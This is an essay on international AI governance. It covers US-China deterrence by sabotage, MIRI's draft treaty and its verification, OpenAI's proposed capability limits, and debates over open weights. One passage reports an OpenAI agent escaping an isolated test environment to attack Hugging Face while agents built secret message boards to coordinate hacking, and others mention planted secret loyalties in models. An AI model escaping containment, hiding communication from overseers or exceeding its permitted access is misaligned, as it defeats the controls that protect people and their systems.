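The United States and China could restrain each other's AI without an international body. Either could threaten to disable a project that looked likely to give the other a monopoly. They could also agree on limits for both countries and let each other's inspectors check compliance. Both methods mainly divide the power to stop AI and leave each country to build, direct and profit from its own models.

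### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known version of the threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, now leads Meta's AI work. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and expect to survive it.

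Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, argue that China would have reason to stop an American superintelligence project before it succeeded, whether or not the Americans could control the superintelligence. Washington knows this, so it has a reason not to start one, and the same applies with the countries reversed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two governments are already in this position without any treaty, and that it could lead to a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

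In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe increasingly serious steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying, and might then secretly sabotage a training run so that the model turned out badly. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect its data centres by burying them, because construction would take three to five times as long and the sites would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

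Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors. Even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they expect a country that ran the process at full speed to lose control of it. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

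### What the threat needs in order to work

MAIM can work only if a state can see its rival's project, both sides know what would provoke an attack, the attack would succeed, and the attacker could bear the retaliation. Critics have questioned all of these conditions.

Satellites can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, and an important discovery may leave no physical trace. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, partly because a state could not be sure how far its rival had got. Hendrycks and colleagues would have states use spies to find out. They think one undiscovered flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would be enough to let a state watch most AI companies. That may be true today, but the companies are trying to improve their security, and measures that protect the model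 weights from theft also hinder a rival's spies. A state could instead use the threat of attack to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that an AI inspector could read a developer's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

The two sides would also need to know where the red line was. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the line would have to come early enough for a rival to notice and respond. (He is not the Abecassis behind the bridge-power partnership.) If a recursion sped up research tenfold and a rival government took three months to detect it and act, the leader would have made two and a half years' worth of progress by then.

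Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics by defending deterrence as the best option. A vague red line can deter, because a government that doesn't know exactly where it lies may stay well short of it. But the leading companies have already gone part of the way to complete automation, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests. Beijing may have to wait until it is too late if only complete automation counts as a recursion, while an American company may have crossed the line already if partial automation counts.

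Even a successful attack might not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer with backup copies of its weights might recover even faster. China would also have to stop several American companies. If it attacked five projects, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it would have only a 33% chance of stopping all five. MAIM therefore works best against a single national project, which gives a government that fears sabotage one reason not to merge its developers.

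The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, pointed out that the Cold War's mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Hendrycks and colleagues offer two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States carried out neither attack, and the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb. The countries whose nuclear sites were attacked, such as Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

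A covert cyberattack would be safer for the attacker, since training runs often go wrong by themselves and the victim might suspect a fault. But it would be a poor deterrent, because a developer that blamed a fault would try again. To deter a rival, the attacker would have to reveal itself and accept a greater risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other to make war less likely, and to put large data centres far from cities so that fewer people would die if war broke out.

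Events in 2026 give MAIM little support as a description of how states already behave. American companies openly used AI to speed up their own research, and no government is publicly known to have disabled a project in response. China might have tried covert sabotage, or might not have believed that superintelligence was close, but fear of an attack did not visibly slow the companies. The threat could become more serious if a government announced a crash programme to dominate the world, which is the main case Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

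### MIRI's draft treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause as unenforceable, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MIRI tried to solve this problem in November 2025 with a draft treaty by David Abecassis and three co-authors, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and they want to delay it until researchers know how to align it, which might take decades.

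The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The limits apply to the total number of calculations in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before developers train it:

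| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ calculations | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and the relevant ban | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
| Training runs below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Connecting chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

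These limits are strict. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, three times the limit. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40% of their top speed, could do 10²⁴ calculations in about 25 minutes. MacAskill's joint project would set the limit for outsiders a thousand times higher. People could still use existing models under the stricter limits, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

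Within 120 days, each country would have to find and declare its larger groups of AI chips. Owners could keep their chips, but might have to move smaller groups into bigger data centres. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the coalition.

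The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training frontier models. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that once needed 27 times as much computing. A single invention can also greatly reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, according to the same research.

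If a country outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could go on to disrupt the project. The treaty would still depend partly on the threat of sabotage. It would make that threat clearer, because a number of calculations is a much better red line than a disputable judgment about how much of its own research an AI is doing.

### What inspectors could and could not check

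Large data centres are the easiest part to verify. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably use buildings, power consumption and other evidence to find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because so few companies make the most advanced processors and memory. China's own chip industry would need close attention, though, and existing chips would be harder to trace. If SemiAnalysis is right about how many restricted chips have reached China, sales records wouldn't reliably show where existing chips are now.

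Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or repeat a declared task to see if it gave the same result. For now they would need to be in the building. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use, even if a government tried to falsify the reports.

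Research is much harder to monitor than hardware, because a good idea can fit on a whiteboard. MIRI estimates that thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, spying and rewards for whistleblowers. But a Chinese researcher who reported a secret state project would take an enormous risk, and American researchers might reasonably object to government surveillance of their whole profession.

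MIRI's draft also assumed that inspectors could concentrate on training, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing substantially to superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this reason no longer holds. A country could obey every limit on training and still use existing models to develop better algorithms. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking those models to do, which would mean reading a great deal of private and commercial work. MIRI warned that verification would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

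### How a cheating state might gain

The draft gives enough detail to estimate what a state could do with a hidden data centre. These figures use MIRI's assumption that the chips run at half their top speed:

| Hidden H100s | Difficulty of finding them, according to MIRI | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Calculations in a year, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard, but within the rules | 2 years | Half |
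| 100 | Probably quite hard | 4 months | 3 times |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 31 times |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 310 times |

With 1,000 hidden chips, a state could do about ten times as many calculations in a year as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. That would be a serious violation, but not enough to catch up with the best models of 2026, let alone to build superintelligence by today's methods. The hidden chips would become more dangerous if secret research also continued. Three years of progress at the usual rate would make those 1,000 chips as useful as 27,000 are now. A small secret team would probably progress more slowly than a worldwide industry, unless AI did much of its work.

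A state could also leave the treaty openly and race to build superintelligence before others could stop it. It could start quickly, because MIRI would let existing chips stay in use. Leaving those chips in use favours the United States, which has about five times as much AI compute as China and could finish the same training run in a fifth of the time. Chinese leaders might therefore refuse to freeze the present distribution of chips. The council could limit the production of new chips, but that alone would not remove the American advantage. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay a race to superintelligence by a decade or more, but people would then lose most of the AI services they use now.

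The treaty's vetoes would create another opportunity to cheat. If illegal research made training more efficient, the limits would have to fall to stay equally safe. Three years of progress at the normal rate would require lowering a limit of 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²². The technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to an extension, and the cheating country could refuse. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections, and its consensus rule, taken literally, would let either country block an inspection of its own sites unless another article overrode that rule. A safer rule would require both countries to agree to loosen a limit but let either one tighten it or order an inspection.

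### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit how capable it may become. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and the two presidents formally established the dialogue at a summit in Washington a few days later. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

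The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More seriously, neither government has made clear what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

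A working channel between the American and Chinese governments could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese computers. Chinese leaders might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick warning could persuade them otherwise. But the US government could give that warning only if American companies promptly told it about their accidents. Officials might also delay a warning because it would reveal a weakness.

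Treasury Secretary Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

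It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that it was still due. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and Bessent spoke about the visit the day after their meeting. The Reuters report of his remarks, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no separate session. The two presidents may have discussed AI themselves without their officials holding the planned exchange.

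Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This seems to cover much more than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Its exact meaning matters. If a person must approve every attack, the agreement would restrict the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support, but if a person only has to approve the start of a major operation, drones could then choose their own targets. Bessent's words fit either reading. An inspector would also struggle to tell whether an officer had considered an AI's advice or just pressed a button. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have given assurances about keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions, but doubt that every nuclear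 power would honor them.

The agreement is still useful, because both governments would be safer if neither let a machine start a war. A limit on AI's capabilities would be much harder to negotiate, because the side that is ahead would have to give up an advantage it wants to keep. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their technological lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to chips days before the summit. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

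### OpenAI's proposal and the calls for a ban

Some companies in the race have also begun to discuss limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before moving past each new level of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want AI companies to agree on these limits.

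Altman and Brockman's argument goes further than the usual case for testing, because they think that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

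Such a limit needs a measure of how smart an AI is. OpenAI refers to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, its perplexity over the two words is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text and counts words the same way.

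Perplexity is less suitable for comparing AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word of web text better than people did, though they were far worse than people at most useful work. Regulators would therefore have to work out which perplexity corresponded to a dangerous level of skill at planning or hacking, and a developer might be able to improve those skills without changing the score much.

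In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if an outside body decides when to loosen the limits, but it would be fair if the companies decided themselves, because each has a commercial reason to find its own safeguards convincing. OpenAI also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it is proposing conditions for continuing rather than a halt.

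In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. MIRI's draft treaty shows what enforcing such a ban might involve. MIRI would also want alignment researchers to have had years of success before governments lifted the ban.

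The conditions would be difficult to apply. A scientific consensus can take decades, and governments would have to decide whose opinion counted and how to measure public support. But the ban would stay in place while it was unclear whether the conditions had been met, whereas under OpenAI's plan a generous reading of the evidence could let development continue. People who think loss of control is likely will prefer to risk keeping a ban too long. Those who expect superintelligence to cure diseases soon, and think it fairly easy to control, may prefer to risk letting development continue when it should stop.

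### A limit with two people holding the veto

If the United States and China stopped each other from building superintelligence, neither could use it to rule the other. Other countries would no longer have to fear a single dominant power, and no president or company chief in either country could use superintelligence for a coup. But existing AI could still help a ruler replace disobedient officials, and neither MAIM nor MIRI's treaty does anything to prevent that.

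Both proposals would leave the decisions to very few governments. Under MAIM, only a state with excellent spies, hackers and weapons could stop a rival's project, so Kenya could not deter anyone. Under MIRI's draft, a university in Nairobi would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model on 16 H100s for two weeks. The Dutch government would need consent from both the United States and China before letting ASML sell machines for making AI chips to another member of the treaty. The council might invite other governments to join its discussions or become members, but it would not have to.

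MIRI accepts that its treaty could help authoritarian governments, which would gain registers of chips and information about researchers. It argues that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but it would be less persuasive if the danger were decades away and the two governments had meanwhile used the treaty to control other countries' industries.

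The type of limit also affects how equal the two leading countries would be. A limit on ability, such as OpenAI's, would let followers catch up while the leader waited. If the best American models reached the limit tomorrow, Chinese developers might reach it about seven months later, and others could follow. The United States could still run far more copies of its models. MIRI's ban on large training runs and new research would preserve much of the existing gap between models, except where developers had published their weights.

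Giving more countries a veto over everything would make the system fairer but could paralyse it, because any member could protect a country that cheats. Instead, other countries could have a veto only over loosening the limits. India, Brazil and the European Union, for example, could each block a proposal to allow larger models, but not an inspection. This would stop the United States and China from agreeing privately to resume the race, which is why they would probably resist it and would be the main reason for other countries to ask for it.

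## Spreading AI as widely as possible

Under MIRI's treaty, a university in Nairobi would need American and Chinese consent to train even a small model. Today it can download one of China's best models and run it without asking anyone. Some people want everyone to have that freedom, so that capable AI reaches as many individuals, companies and governments as possible and nobody can use it to dominate people who have none.

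### What subscribers, downloaders and developers can do

"Wide access" is ambiguous, because a person might use a model through a company's service, download its weights or train a frontier model from scratch. These give very different powers:

| Power | Using a company's service | Having the weights | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | No | Altered versions only | Yes |
| Direct | Within the company's rules | Yes, by training the model further | Yes |
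| Use | Until the company or a government withdraws it | As long as the hardware lasts | Yes |
| Inspect | Its answers only | The weights, but usually not the training data | Everything |
| Stop | No | One's own copy only | Yes, unless the weights get out |
| Profit | From work done with it | From services built on it, if the licence allows | Yes |

Publishing a model's weights gives more people the power to use and direct it, but nearly eliminates the power to stop it. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. When Anthropic shut off two of its models in June, its customers lost them everywhere. If Anthropic had published the weights, copies around the world would have kept running, and no government could have recalled them.

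People who download a model also need computers to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips, which together cost more than half a million dollars at 2025 prices. Meta's much smaller Muse Glimmer can run on a single consumer graphics chip (Heath, 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*). A household can therefore run a small model and a ministry can run a large one, but very few organisations can afford the billions of dollars it takes to train a frontier model.

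### The case for plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, novelist and clean-technology investor, calls the widest distribution of AI "plural AI". In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing how its government lied to people. He also argues that no developer has a natural monopoly, because customers can switch between language models much more easily than between operating systems. Competition between closed developers already makes a monopoly less likely, and open weights make it less likely still. People could also use models from different developers to check one another.

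In a July essay, Naam contrasted this with a "Singleton", a single superintelligence built by the first trustworthy people able to do so. He thinks the burden of proof is on those who prefer the Singleton, because fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while fear of tyranny rests on a century of history. A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

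Naam's rule about the burden of proof is sensible for dangers that appear gradually, since people can learn from early accidents, but less so when the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. He says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself" could pose a material risk of extinction. That would cover an AI that escaped control, but not a person who used an obedient AI to kill millions of people, which wider access could also make possible.

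Mark Zuckerberg makes a similar case for distribution in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), which promises everyone a personal agent, with a free version for billions of people. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, summarises his argument that the courts would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer but fairer than now if everyone had one, and that the same is true of superintelligent hackers and business advisers. He also thinks no single AI could be aligned with everyone, because people's interests conflict, so each agent should pursue its own user's goals. Two agents whose users were in a dispute would then restrain each other, much as opposing lawyers do.

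Meta would benefit from spreading AI widely. It earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so it can afford to give away models that OpenAI and Anthropic need to sell. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that Zuckerberg's policy proposals, including legal protection for distillation and fewer restrictions on training data, closely match the company's interests. (The author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest, because free models undercut their prices. Zuckerberg is giving a committee of Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, but Heath notes that Zuckerberg's supervoting shares let him effectively choose the board.

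Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, is more worried about who can do research. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best systems only if a few companies let them.

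Konwinski's remedy is a research commons with public and charitable money, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He compares it to the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new services without a telephone company's approval. Databricks sells tools for adapting open models, so it could gain from such a commons. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and admits a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would probably be better at inspecting frontier models than at building rivals to them. It could still enable many more people to find dangerous faults, and unlike published weights, it could exclude someone who misused the model.

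### What Chinese open weights have changed

Kimi K3 made these arguments much less theoretical. When Moonshot announced the model on July 16, the company's own tests showed it beating Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena, a public ranking, while costing 40% less.

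That headline was exaggerated, because in October the best open-weight model was still about half a year behind the leading models at hacking. But a six-month-old model can still do most office work. Mozilla's chief technology officer compared using a frontier model for everyday tasks to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

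Open weights limit how far ahead of other countries the United States can get. A country with enough chips can run the best published model, so it need not be much further behind than that model is. If American companies lose routine business to free models, they will also have less money for their next training runs. But publication doesn't reduce the American lead in compute, and American developers can study the Chinese weights too, so China gives up any advantage it had in the models it publishes.

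American open weights would help China in the same way. Zuckerberg wants the United States to stay ahead, supports chip export controls and says that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable. If Meta published its best model on the day it finished training, Chinese developers would immediately have a model that cost billions to make. He can support both open weights and an American lead only by publishing models that are somewhat behind the best. Muse Glimmer fits that description, since Meta distilled it from its larger proprietary system (Fortune, 2026).

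Spreading AI widely gives smaller countries a good deal of independence. If Kenya's health ministry ran Kimi K3 on its own machines, the US government could not switch it off as it did Anthropic's models, and neither could Moonshot. The ministry could also train the model on Swahili medical terms without sending patients' records abroad. But it would still need foreign chips and depend on Moonshot to publish new versions.

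The ministry would also have to trust a model it could not fully examine. Someone might have planted a secret loyalty in the model, and outsiders can seldom detect one without checking the training data, which developers who publish weights usually keep private.

### One attacker among many users

The main objection to spreading AI widely is that a few users could do enormous harm. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, governments might have banned glass, but somebody would still have destroyed a city.

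Bostrom hypothesises that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, no global authority can reliably solve shared problems, and people have very varied motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

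An attack that is hard to carry out can still threaten civilisation if it is deadly enough. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if five semi-skilled people could make a pathogen capable of killing billions with a year's work. If the same effort produced one small nuclear bomb instead, most cities would probably survive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but used a harmless strain, a mistake that an AI tutor might have corrected.

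A small calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person able to carry out a catastrophic attack has a one in a million chance of attempting it in a given year, independently of the others, and every attempt succeeds unless somebody stops it. With n such people, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

The last column shows what share of attempts defenders would have to stop to keep that chance at 1%:

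| Able people | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Attempts to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | None |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | None |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 90% |
| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the number of people able to carry out an attack could be far below the number of downloads. A would-be attacker with a perfect recipe still needs a laboratory, materials and practice. Bostrom suggests limiting the danger by controlling access to what an attacker needs. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for researchers, so that DNA synthesis machines need not be sold to anybody who wants one. If such controls kept the number of people able to carry out an attack at 10,000, it would matter much less that ten million others had the same model.

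The same formula can describe the risk of concentrated AI. If five leaders controlled it and each had a 2% chance of abusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 9.6%, about the same as with 100,000 potential attackers. Leaders may well be far more likely than ordinary people to abuse such power, for the same reasons people distrust a single project. Unlike a pandemic that has killed billions, though, tyranny can sometimes be undone, because a population can overthrow a tyrant.

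Bostrom leaves it open whether the world is vulnerable in this way, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it isn't. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom says that a general defence against technologies like easily made nuclear bombs would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Whoever ran that surveillance would have the sort of power that plural AI is supposed to prevent, and Naam calls such solutions a risk factor for totalitarianism.

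### Giving defenders time

People who favour wide access reply that wide access helps defenders too. Naam argues that organisations can secure their own systems only if they have good tools. Zuckerberg says that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its faults. His example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that relied on open models to patch weaknesses during a security incident in summer 2026.

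An OpenAI agent had attacked Hugging Face that summer after getting out of a supposedly isolated test environment, according to Platformer. Other agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking, and rebuilt them after OpenAI deleted them. Keeping the model's weights private therefore did not prevent the attack. But OpenAI could isolate and monitor its own agents afterwards, which it could not have done with copies on other people's computers.

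In the calculation, if the number of people able to attack rises tenfold, the share of attacks that get past the defences must fall to a tenth to keep the danger constant. Software defenders might manage this, because one patch can protect every computer that installs it. But patches take time to spread, and meanwhile attackers can work out the weaknesses from them, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox. Biological defence is slower still. A laboratory may design a vaccine in days, but factories then have to make billions of doses and nurses have to give them.

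The defence will also be uneven. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME in 2024 that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a far greater threat to countries with new institutions and little money than to Silicon Valley. A free model would help a small hospital in such a country only if someone there had time to use it.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to change the balance between attack and defence directly, by speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software, air filters that remove viruses and faster vaccines, without putting them under one authority's control. Much of his wealth comes from Ethereum, which is itself decentralised, but cleaner air would be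 useful whoever controlled AI.

Buterin doesn't think defence is certain to win. Although he is a prominent advocate of decentralisation, he would give three international bodies the power to stop industrial AI chips if milder rules proved inadequate. The chips would run only while the bodies signed approvals every week. By withholding their signatures, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two, long enough to prepare for a dangerous new capability.

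Staged release is a less drastic way to give defenders time. The developer lets selected defenders use a model before the public does so that they can find and fix weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer could later open the service to everyone, and publish the weights only once defences were good enough. Until then, it could still reverse its decision.

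This works only while no equally capable model is public. The best open-weight models are about half a year behind, so defenders have roughly that long between the first private use of a closed model and the release of a similar open one. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, which left hardly any extra time. The developer also chooses who counts as a defender, and it is more likely to choose a bank or a defence ministry than a water company in rural Kenya. Governments could publish the criteria and fund help for small organisations, but they would need to act within months.

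Zuckerberg opposes delaying American releases by even a month, though he would let the government examine partly trained models. There is a real argument for moving quickly and repairing the damage from cyberattacks, since people usually survive the first mistake. He admits that biological weapons call for more humility and says Meta would adjust its strategy if harmful examples appeared, but that may be too late for a model whose weights are already public. Platformer also complains that he never explains how his approach would deal with an engineered pandemic or any other harm people cannot correct by trial and error.

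### The same model on unequal computers

Even if everyone had the best model and nobody misused it, power could remain concentrated, because a company with a million chips could run far more copies than a person with one, and run them for longer. PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everybody does, but leaves out the case in between, where everybody has some and a few have vastly more.

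Extra copies are more useful for some tasks than others. In a dispute over a broken washing machine, a thousand AI lawyers would hardly do better than one, so Zuckerberg's hope for fairer courts may be justified in small cases. But a company defending a huge patent claim could use all thousand to search for errors in the other side's evidence. In scientific research, hacking and weapons design, a thousand copies can try a thousand approaches, and the side with the most compute would have a lasting advantage.

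Zuckerberg's own plan would distribute compute unequally. Paying users would bid for it in an auction, which he says would direct it to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so a drug company developing a baldness treatment could outbid a clinic looking for a cheap malaria drug.

He does see a danger in letting companies keep most of the compute for themselves. He expects every competitive developer to devote a substantial amount of compute to AI that improves itself, and wants the industry to commit the "significant majority" of its compute to people's individual goals. He doesn't say how large that majority should be or who would check. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had compute equivalent to 6.1 million H100 chips. If 70% of that were divided equally among a billion people,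 about 230 people would share each chip, and the companies would keep an average of more than 360,000 chips each.

Self-improvement could widen the gap further. Zuckerberg says an AI that improved its own efficiency could theoretically get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If a company with 5% of the world's compute kept such a gain secret, it could do about five times as much AI work as everyone else combined. Publishing the weights of last year's models would do little to restrain that company.

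Open developers also have trouble keeping up because they have less money. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Konwinski hopes that scarcity will lead researchers in a commons to find better methods, but if they publish those methods, the largest companies can use them on far more chips.

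A government could reduce the inequality by buying compute for universities, hospitals and small firms, or by requiring cloud companies to reserve some for them. This would let many more people use AI for serious work, and access could be withdrawn from someone trying to make a weapon. But the government would then decide who received the compute, and it might favour its supporters.
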